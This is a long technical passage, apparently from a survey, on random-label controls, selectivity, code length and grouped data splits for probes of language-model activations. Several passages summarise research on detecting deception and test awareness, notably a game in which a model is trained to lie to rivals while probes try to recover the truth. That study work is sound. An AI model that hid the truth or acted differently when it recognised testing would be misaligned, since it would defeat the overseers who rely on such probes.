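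A linear probe predicted success from a single activation, with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested it only on questions it had not been trained on. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could still score above chance by detecting how far along an activation was. Position therefore qualifies as a unit for random labels, because it recurs in new questions and could help on the real task.

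Their "origin control" gives one fixed random label to all activations at the same position, such as the tenth token of every chain for a task, while preserving the overall success rate. A probe can learn these labels only by recovering the position. Their "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each fold of the data. This keeps each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there. The table shows the average AUROC over the 25 tasks, at the layer they report for each model.

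| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recover position to some extent, and selectivity against it measures what they decode beyond position. The within-position control measures how much position alone could have helped on the real task. Its scores are close to 0.5, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the real AUROC, and the probes must be separating successes from failures at the same position. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task.

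The two controls also have different ceilings. Position completely determines the origin labels, so a perfect lookup table would have an AUROC close to 1. The ceiling of the within-position control depends on how much the success rate varies. For example, if 30% of activations succeeded in the first half of every chain and 10% in the second half, a probe that used only which half an activation came from would have an AUROC of about 0.66.

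Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each control probe with the same penalty on large weights that they had chosen for the real probe. Choosing the penalty for the control labels instead might have raised the control scores and so lowered selectivity. This seems unlikely to change the overall result, given how far apart the real and control scores are, but it could matter for the weakest probes.

They also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, using only the within-position control. The random label for the tenth token in one task has no relation to the random label for the tenth token in another, so memorising labels under the origin control couldn't help on a different task. The same problem would arise if an experimenter trained a truth probe on random labels for cities and then tested it on statements about animals. The within-position control still makes sense across tasks, because success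 might decline with position in a similar way in each. On other tasks, its probes had a mean AUROC of 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

Neuroscientists use the same approach when they decode information from brain activity. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* shuffles the labels of one variable only among trials that match on the other variables, for example separately within rewarded and unrewarded trials. This breaks the link between the neurons and the shuffled variable but preserves that variable's relation to reward.

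For a truth probe, an experimenter could shuffle the real labels among statements that end in the same country. If 60 statements ending in "China" are true and 4 are false, a probe that always answers "true" for China will be right about 94% of the time on those statements, both before and after the shuffle. High control accuracy would then reveal the confound. An experimenter can therefore sometimes use random labels to detect a confound, but only after thinking of it and finding a way to sort the statements by it.

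### Moving whole groups of labels

*Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a statistics paper, distinguishes shuffling observations within a block from exchanging whole blocks without changing the order inside them. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled within blocks, treating each position as a block. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, exchanged whole blocks.

Jiang probed small networks that had learned to track a changing quantity, such as how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested. Each position in a sequence has a label. For the control, Jiang gave sequences the full series of labels from other sequences, in their original order. The labeled depth still rises or falls by one at each step, and each position keeps its usual mix of depths across sequences, but the labels no longer match the brackets.

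Control accuracy for nesting depth was about 24% at every layer, the same as guessing from position alone. This is a more realistic baseline than the 9% expected from guessing uniformly among the 11 possible depths. Accuracy on the real labels reached 100%, about 76 points above the control. Jiang kept each sequence entirely in the training set or the test set, so memorising a trajectory could not help at test, and the control therefore doesn't measure memorisation.

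Keeping labels in order can also matter when neighbouring examples are alike. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* classified brain recordings by whether a patient was responding to treatment, a state that lasts for long stretches. Besides an ordinary shuffle, it used a control that shifted each patient's sequence of labels by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. According to the paper, an ordinary shuffle would break up the stretches and exaggerate the difference between real and control scores.

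In the running example, every city has the same four labels in the same order: true, true, false, false. Swapping labels between whole groups, such as Paris and Lyon, would therefore change nothing, and the "control" accuracy would equal the real accuracy.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) avoids this problem. It trained classifiers to detect how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, using four labels and several examples for each scenario. For its permutation test, it drew a random one-to-one relabelling for each scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's training examples, so "Favors" might become "Challenges" throughout one scenario and "Unresolved" throughout another. It then tested the classifier on a separate benchmark with the real labels, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

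With only two labels, a relabelling either keeps them or swaps them. For the truth dataset, the experimenter would flip a coin for each city and, on tails, swap the "true" and "false" labels on all four of its statements. Each city would still have two statements labelled "true" and two labelled "false", and statements that make the same claim would still share a label.

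## The view that random labels test the wrong thing

Assigning random labels to the right units can show how much a probe could gain by memorizing labels. Critics question whether this is worth measuring, some because they reject selectivity as a criterion and others because they worry more about confounds.

### Whether a probe should be bad at memorising

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that the best probe is simply the one that predicts the real labels best. They treat probing as a way of estimating mutual information, which is how much an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

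$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the activation, which is 1 bit for a balanced truth label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new statements can't be lower than it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about truth. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits per statement, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. If a deep network gets down to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9, so the deep network gives the better estimate however many weights it has.

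On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is "a false dichotomy". Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. They suggested that a flexible probe combines separate clues in ways that misrepresent the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe makes fewer errors overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what the model encodes.

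Pimentel and colleagues derive an awkward consequence of the argument from information. If a model's activations preserve a sentence, they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the words do. The same goes for truth, because the words "The city of Paris is in France" determine whether the sentence is true. Even an untrained model's activations would contain all of this information if they preserved the words. A good enough probe could extract it. For instance, a second language model could reconstruct the sentence and classify it as true or false, but its accuracy would show only that the second model contained the geographical facts. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe reveals nothing about the representations. They suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, but don't propose a way to measure this.

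Their defence of memorisation is also weaker for truth than for grammar. A language model has to memorise facts such as where Paris is, but a control task penalises only the probe's memorisation of labels from its own training set. Those memorised labels don't help show which facts the model has learned.

### Changing the activations instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline. Their alternative to the control task is a control function $c$, which keeps the real labels and removes information from the activations. For part-of-speech tagging, they replaced BERT's activation for each word with a vector from fastText, an older system that ignores context. They call the difference in information the gain:

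$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probes found reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. The estimated gain from BERT was positive in only five of 11 languages. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also reveal the word. Negative estimates, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish, therefore mean that the BERT probes missed information that was there.

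Garg's wording-only classifier is in effect a control function for truth, because it learns the real labels without anything the language model adds to the input. It scored 0.99 on the "x is larger than y" statements, so a truth probe with an accuracy of 0.97 on them would have a gain of −2 points in accuracy, despite its high selectivity against shuffled labels. The control function reveals the confound because it preserves the connection between wording and truth, which random labels break.

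Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two kinds of control are nevertheless equivalent. They write the cross-entropy of a probe as

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. A low cross-entropy can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so they consider Hewitt and Liang's distinction valid. (The last term is never negative, though, so good learning can't make up for missing information.) They then show that selectivity, if one measures it in cross-entropy, has almost the same error as the gain.

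Their proof requires both controls to be completely random. The control labels must be independent of the activations, and the altered activations must be independent of the real labels. A separate coin flip for each statement meets this requirement. Hewitt and Liang's control tags don't meet it, because each tag depends on the word, which can be identified from the activations. The fastText vectors don't either, because they predict parts of speech very well. The proof therefore doesn't cover either method as its inventors used it.

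Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give little evidence that the two criteria agree. They computed both for more than 10,000 probe settings and found rank correlations between them of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were similar. But correlations this close to zero mean that the two criteria would often choose different probes.

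### Measuring effort by code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of how easy information is to extract. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, $n$ labels from $K$ classes take $n \log_2 K$ bits, so a truth label takes one bit. A probe can compress the labels, but the total must also account for the probe itself.

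With one of their codes, the variational code, the message includes a description of the probe's weights. With the other, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, the first without compression. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. A label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$. The total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples.

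Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows accuracy in percent and online code length in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

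On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones in eight of the ten settings tested. The random tags still took far more bits to send, and their code was longer in every setting. The variational code also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

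For truth, take the 1,600 statements of the running example. Suppose the first block has 50 labels and each later block doubles the number sent, up to 1,600. Suppose also that the probes trained on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 statements encode the next block at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per label. The real labels then cost

$$50 + 25 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 80 = 265 \text{ bits}.$$

On average, no code can describe random labels in fewer bits than the number of coin flips that produced them. The online code usually needs more bits, because related statements can fall in the same block, where the probe has to predict both labels before seeing either. The last column gives the online code's expected length for a probe that remembers the label of every unit it has seen and assigns a probability of one half to the rest.

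| Unit that gets one random label | Coin flips | Online code, perfect memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 1,600 | 1,600 bits |
| Proposition | 800 | about 1,070 bits |
| City | 400 | about 580 bits |
| Template | 2 | about 50 bits |

Code length distinguishes tracking truth from remembering propositions much better than accuracy does. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random labels for propositions has a selectivity of only seven points, but the code lengths in this example differ by a factor of four. Remembering propositions takes one bit for every new proposition, whereas a direction that tracks truth works on new propositions once the probe has learned it.

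Under this measure, a badly calibrated probe can need more than one bit for each random label. If it assigns 99% probability to every answer it gives and is right half the time, each label takes about 3.3 bits on average, so a long control code may partly reflect overconfidence. The choice of unit matters as much as before, because random labels for templates take fewer bits to send than the real labels. A simple confound also compresses the real labels as well as truth does.

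### Control accuracy on an untrained model

Li and colleagues raise a different problem in *Probing via Prompting*. They predicted parts of speech from GPT-2 using a logistic probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and prompting. For the prompting, they kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained 200 artificial tokens to put before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. They repeated all three with a copy of GPT-2 whose weights they had reset to random values.

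| Method | Real, trained model | Control, trained model | Selectivity | Real, random model | Control, random model | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Logistic probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Prompting was the least selective method on the trained model, but on the random model it barely beat the 12.6% accuracy of always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Control accuracy was lower on the random model for all three methods, by 67 points for prompting. It should have been about the same on both models if it depended only on the method. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy cannot be attributed to the probe alone.

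Hewitt and Liang would partly agree. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. The same caution applies to truth probes when the random labels are assigned to cities or propositions. The same probe may have lower control accuracy at one layer than at another because the city is harder to identify there. This problem doesn't arise when each statement has its own random label.

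### Selectivity as context for accuracy

The usual reply to these objections is that selectivity need not decide which probe to use. Hewitt and Liang write that it "puts linguistic task accuracy in context" with the probe's capacity to memorise. They also used it to choose settings by hand, so people who make this reply give up part of the original proposal. But Hewitt and Liang didn't apply it strictly. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer had 92.3% accuracy and a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler, bilinear probe had 89.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 6.6. They concluded that one might reasonably choose the more accurate probe, since some of the information seemed inaccessible to the simpler one.

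A researcher can therefore choose the truth probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, as Pimentel and colleagues would, and still report its control accuracy. A high control accuracy means that memorisation could account for some of the probe's accuracy on the real labels, provided that remembering the unit would help predict them, but it is no reason to reject the probe.

### Confounds that survive random labels

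*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether a probe has used spurious features. We also can't tell when selectivity is high, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection to everything in the activations at once. A large drop in accuracy shows that the real labels were related to something in the activations, but not whether it was truth.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each to represent deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe on the model Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A test with 5,000 permutations gave p < 0.0002, the smallest possible value for that number of permutations. But each type of reasoning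 came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark's format.

To test this, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to subtract from the activations whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes. They conclude that the separation was "entirely format-driven", but this result doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. The benchmark labels and the reasoning-type labels are identical, so subtracting what one predicts also removes what the other predicts. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented types of reasoning perfectly. They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that subtracts only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

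Their study does show that neither perfect accuracy nor a tiny p-value can distinguish two labels that always agree. A truth dataset would have two such labels, truth and source, if its true statements came from an encyclopedia and its false ones from a language model.

Jayabahu makes this point precisely in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter. On ally trials, the prescribed answer is always the true bit, so a probe trained on those trials to detect the truth has the same weights as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. Every random-label control must therefore give the two probes the same selectivity.

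The labels differ only on rival trials, where they are opposites, so the two AUROCs must sum to 1. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival trial in the evaluation falsely. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial detected the true bit in the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so someone who took the ally-trained probes for truth probes might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

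The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples and also had labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probes may also have been decoding a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one model, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against direct copying.

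Training on ally trials also doesn't always produce a detector of the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained this way detected the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When two labels coincide in the training data, researchers can determine which one the probe follows only by testing it on trials where the labels differ.

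In more ordinary data, the confound usually but not always matches the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. Lu computed a direction from one subject by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. The tests used only answers that the model had confidently misjudged. In all eight tests on the other subject, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher along the direction than correct answers that it rejected.

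The direction therefore followed the model's opinion of its answer, even though Lu found it using only correctness labels. In related tests, Lu compared directions that separate opinion from correctness with shuffled labels and random directions, and found the same pattern. A probe that uses such a direction could look accurate on most data while missing the errors the model believes.

### Directions moved to new data

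Another difficulty arises when researchers train a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen trained a probe on a question-answering dataset to detect conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. Yen then tested it unchanged on claims that the model had extracted from biographies in which Yen had altered a year. The probe had to distinguish 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year from 62 in which it had copied the altered one.

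The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. Permuting the labels of the claims gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest the test could produce. For groups of this size, the AUROC of a fixed score on permuted labels has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so about 95% of permutations should give an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.59. But when Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, the middle 95% of AUROCs at that layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

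Permuting the labels tests whether one particular score is related to them, while sampling random directions measures how often an arbitrary score would be related to them. If the two groups of claims differ in any feature that strongly affects the activations, many directions will separate them to some extent, and some will do so very well. Probes trained directly on these claims separated the groups easily, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer tested.

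Shuffling the training labels doesn't solve the problem. Yen also trained probes on the question-answering data with shuffled labels and applied them to the biographies. The real probe exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these probes at four of 21 layers, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions only at layer 28. One possible reason, which Yen didn't test, is that a probe has to use small differences between similar examples to fit arbitrary labels, whereas a random direction mostly picks up the features that vary most.

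The result at layer 28 is fragile. After correction for testing 21 layers, it was significant with two methods of drawing random directions but not with a third, which matched the spread of the claims' activations.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, explains that a control designed for memorisation does not carry over unchanged to a direction fixed in advance, because that direction has not been fitted to the new dataset's labels and its capacity to memorise them is irrelevant. But the researcher can vary how to construct the direction. Noël examined directions for detecting whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, which researchers compute by subtracting average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce a test. Across four sizes of one model family, changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation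 between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94.

Noël also found that a direction with no information about testing could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores. The test set compares synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which differ in many ways besides whether they are tests. Noël used random labels and random directions as controls, and found that the two controls differed more in spread than in average. Truth directions often come from the same subtraction of averages, so they can have the same problem.

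A more demanding null uses directions built in the same way as the real one, but from a meaningless contrast. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tests directions for detecting deception built from contrasts between personas. Its null splits the personas at random into groups of 12 and 13, which in effect gives each persona a random label. The median AUROC of these random contrasts ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across the reported tests. In one test, the real directions scored 0.899 and passed, because the 97.5th percentile of the null was 0.814. In another, they scored 0.912 but failed, because that percentile was 0.938. Comparing the scores with 0.5 would not have shown which test the directions passed and which they failed.

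### The defence of random labels

Defenders of random labels can accept all these findings, because a control can exclude one explanation without excluding the others. Sahoo and colleagues' permutation test correctly rejected the hypothesis that the labels were unrelated to the activations, but it would be a mistake to infer from that result that the model represents types of reasoning. This defence works only for researchers who claim no more than the control can support.

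Researchers still need to check for memorisation after removing a confound. Jayabahu split the trials at random and notes that the same prompt configurations may occur in both the training and test sets. The probes that scored 1.000 could therefore have benefited from recognising prompts, even though their training data separated truth from the prescribed answer. Giving each prompt configuration one random label would show how well the probes could use this recognition. In the version where the model had to infer the bit, Jayabahu also trained probes on two prompt templates and tested them on two others. From layer 28 on, these probes detected the bit with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, which recognising familiar prompts could not explain.

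## How paired statements and data splits move control accuracy

Experimenters who use a random-label control to look for mistakes want it to score 50%, while those who use it to measure memorisation expect it to score higher. Others keep related statements on the same side of the train/test split and see no further need for a control. Truth datasets complicate these expectations because they usually consist of matched true and false statements. A probe that has learned nothing about truth can score far below 50% or clearly above it, depending on how the experimenter splits the data and chooses a layer.

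### Scores below 50%

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found very low probe accuracy by accident while testing whether language models represent the exclusive or (XOR) of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Marks trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, using 1,500 city statements and 1,500 negated ones, then repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights for comparison. The copy could still pass on some information about the words, but it had lost any geography the original had learned. Its truth probes scored below the expected accuracy of about 50% on held-out statements.

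A commenter asked how a probe could do worse than guessing, since a probe that finds only noise should learn to always give the more common label. Marks replied that the probe might have learned chance patterns in the training set. For example, if most of the training statements about India happen to be true, the probe may learn to call such statements true. But true and false statements about India are equally common in the whole dataset, so most of those left for testing must be false, and the probe would mislabel them. The commenter accepted this explanation.

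The probes had 5,120 weights for 2,400 training statements, which was more than enough to learn such chance patterns. True and false statements were also exactly balanced, because every statement about a country was paired with its negation.

How far the score falls depends on how many statements share a word. Suppose that $n$ statements name a country, half of them true, and that a probe gives each one the label that is more common among that country's training statements. For any test statement, the other $n-1$ include one more statement with the opposite label than with the same label. If a random 80% of the data goes into training, the opposite label leads there by 0.8 statements on average, with a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{n-1}$. The probe's accuracy is therefore roughly

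$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{2}{\sqrt{n-1}}\right).$$

This gives 47% for 1,000 statements and 42% for 100. The approximation is slightly off for ten statements, where the exact figure is 26%.

The effect is stronger still in the running example, where each city has only four statements and the lookup table for cities got only about 16% of the real labels right. For a true test statement, these are the possibilities:

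| Training labels for the city | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More false than true | 70.4% | Wrong |
| Equally many of each, or none | 26.4% | A guess, right half the time |
| More true than false | 3.2% | Right |

The 16% is the sum of 3.2% and half of 26.4%. Adding more statements about each city would raise it, but adding more cities would not, because each new city would come with its own balanced set of four statements.

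The extreme case is leave-one-out testing, in which the experimenter trains on everything except one item, tests on that item, and repeats this for every item. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) gives the general formula. If $N$ items have an average label of $\mu$, removing one with label $y_j$ leaves a training average of

$$\frac{\mu N - y_j}{N-1},$$

which is always lower when the removed label is 1 than when it is 0. On balanced data, a classifier that always predicts the more common training label scores 0%, however large the dataset is.

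Near-copies with opposite labels have a similar effect, as in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The 24% accuracy came from layer 8, which had little real signal to offset the misleading near-copies. Layer 20 had much more real signal, and accuracy there averaged 88% with the pairs kept together.

Marks randomised the network and kept the real labels. If each statement had instead received its own random label, the expected accuracy would have been 50% on either network, because a surplus of "true" labels for India in training would not predict the labels in the test set. A random-label control has the same problem as Marks's probes only if it preserves the balance of true and false labels. One such control flips a coin for each city to decide whether to keep or swap all of its labels. With a random split, a probe that memorises only each city's majority label in training would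 score about 16% on this control, and a probe that memorises propositions could score 90%. A probe that does some of both might score 50%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for no memorisation.

### Sampling with replacement and using more data

As a remedy, one commenter on Marks's post proposed drawing both the training set and the test set with replacement from the full data, for instance 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two city datasets. Training statements then stay in the pool, so the choice of training set doesn't affect which statements are available for testing. A probe that predicted each country's majority training label would average exactly 50% accuracy.

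The commenter noted that this lets some statements appear in both sets, and thought that was acceptable. That may be true for Marks's purpose, but the overlap is a problem when measuring memorisation. A given statement has a 28% chance of being among 500 draws from 1,500. A probe that memorised its training statements and guessed on the rest would therefore score about 64%, even if each statement had its own random label.

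Marks instead tried a larger dataset of 10,000 inputs, each made of randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Marks saw this mainly as a check that the very low scores don't occur in a larger dataset. The check is reasonable, but the new data differed in structure as well as size. Each of the four words appeared in thousands of inputs, so any imbalance between training and test was tiny, and there were no small groups of matched statements. Just adding more cities to the city statements wouldn't give the same benefit.

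A probe can also score below 50%, regardless of the split, when it has learned a real feature whose relation to truth changes between plain and negated statements. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a direction that separated true plain statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.981 but had an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues saw the same reversal in early layers. Resampling the data would not bring such scores back to 50%. A direction that Vicidomini computed from both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

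### Choosing the best layer

Vicidomini's main experiment shows how a control can score above 50% without any memorisation. It used 45 minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", about facts that the model Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce. Vicidomini divided the pairs into five folds, keeping both statements of each pair in the same fold, then found a truth direction from four folds and tested it on the fifth. Across the model's 29 layers (counting the input embeddings), the highest held-out AUROC was 0.938, at layer 16.

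For the control, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within each pair, reran everything, including the search for the best layer, and recorded the highest AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, these scores averaged 0.588, their 95th percentile was 0.664, and none reached 0.938.

At any single layer, the swapped labels should give an AUROC of about 0.5 on average, but the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. With 45 true and 45 false statements, the AUROC on shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The highest of 28 independent scores would typically be two standard deviations above average, or about 0.62. The embedding layer can't contribute because every statement ends in the same full stop. The actual average of 0.588 is lower, probably because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so tend to give similar scores.

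A control score above 0.5 does no harm if the experimenter chose the real score in the same way, but the right baseline for 0.938 is then 0.588, and using 0.5 would overstate the result. The baseline also depends on the number of pairs. On a mixture of 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Vicidomini's direction scored only 0.638. That would have been below the 95th percentile of the control for the 45 pairs, but it beat all 200 repetitions of its own control, because scores on 250 pairs vary much less by chance.

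Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, explain how to shuffle labels when layers are correlated. They probed the 48 layers of a protein-folding model for sites where drugs can bind. They shuffled labels only within each protein and used the same shuffle at every layer. Drawing a new shuffle for each layer would make the layers look more independent than they are. In Vicidomini's test, this would make the control's highest score too high and the test too strict.

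Ignoring the correlation between layers can make a test too lenient when the layers are summarised in other ways. To find where a signal first appears, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues considered requiring the score to exceed a threshold at three layers in a row. In a simulation with strongly correlated layers, a weak signal that began at layer 20 seemed to begin at layer 1. On shuffled labels from the real model, the rule gave false positives 12 to 17% of the time, though each layer's threshold allowed only 5%. Requiring five layers in a row reduced this to between 4 and 7%.

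### Why swapping labels within pairs leaves the direction unchanged

Vicidomini's control has another unusual property, which is that the shuffled labels have almost no influence on the direction. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which member has the label "true". Vicidomini uses the direction $v$ of unit length along which the signed differences are largest overall, meaning the one that maximises

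$$\sum_i \big(v^\top s_i d_i\big)^2 = \sum_i s_i^2\,\big(v^\top d_i\big)^2 = \sum_i \big(v^\top d_i\big)^2.$$

The signs disappear because $s_i^2 = 1$, so the line through activation space would be the same even if every label were wrong. The labels determine only which end of the line counts as true and the score on the test pairs. The choice of end is a single bit, which Vicidomini sets using the training pairs.

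Two pairs in two dimensions illustrate this. If the differences are $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, the chosen direction is close to the horizontal axis. Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its difference to $(-2, 1)$, which lies on the same line through the origin, so the chosen direction does not change. But the average difference moves from $(2.5, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, so a truth direction computed by subtracting averages would change with every swap.

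A logistic probe with thousands of weights can fit whatever labels it gets, so training it on swapped labels tests both its ability to fit noise and the effect of choosing a layer. Vicidomini's direction can't fit the labels this way, and almost all of the lift in its control comes from the choice of layer. Vicidomini also trained a logistic probe on the 45 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.989, but reported permutation results only for the direction. The control's 95th percentile of 0.664 does not apply to the probe, which would need its own control.

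Like other random labels, labels swapped within pairs can't rule out a confound, such as some words occurring more often in true statements than in false ones. Vicidomini usually read activations at the full stop, where the average AUROC over six models was 0.500 at the embedding layer, before the model has processed the sentence. The average rose to 0.534 when activations were read at the last word, such as "star" or "planet", and this small excess must come from the words themselves.

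### Keeping related statements together

A grouped split is the most direct way to prevent both memorisation and its misleading opposite. In the running example, all the statements about 320 cities would go in the training set and all those about the other 80 in the test set. Memorised labels for cities or propositions would then not help on the test set, so accuracy on the corresponding controls would return to chance. The table compares the ceilings for this split, a random split, and a split that trains on one sentence template and tests on the other.

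| Unit that gets one random label | Random split | Split by city | Split by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proposition | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| City | 99.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under the split by city, the city and proposition controls no longer measure a probe's capacity to memorise. A probe that could memorise a label for every city and a probe that could memorise none would both score 50%, so subtracting the control accuracy would not distinguish them. The controls therefore can't help compare the capacity of different probes, but the split ensures that memorisation did not inflate accuracy on the real labels.

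Comparing the two kinds of split can also show how much memorisation helped. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's factual errors, used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. The table gives the AUROC of two methods when each scientist's questions stayed together and when the split was random.

| Model | Method | Split by person | Random split |
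|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Neural-network probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama | Exact perturbation | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | Neural-network probe | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | Exact perturbation | 0.824 | 0.846 |

The random split raised the neural network's score by 0.14 and 0.19, but the other method's by only 0.01 and 0.02. On Mistral, the neural network scored higher than the other method with the random split, but clearly lower on unfamiliar people. According to the paper, the two evaluations also differed in how they held out data, so repeated people may not explain all of the increase. Still, comparing the splits in this way measures how much familiarity contributed on the real labels, whereas random labels measure only how well a probe could have used it.

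### Grouping by the wrong unit

A grouped split works only if it keeps each unit whose label a probe could remember on one side of the split. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset whose split failed to do this. Its developers held out whole families of examples, and their automatic checks correctly found that no family or exact text appeared on both sides. But each of the 114,321 test examples contained a phrase that also appeared in training and determined the label. The software had recorded this overlap from the start in a file that nobody read closely.

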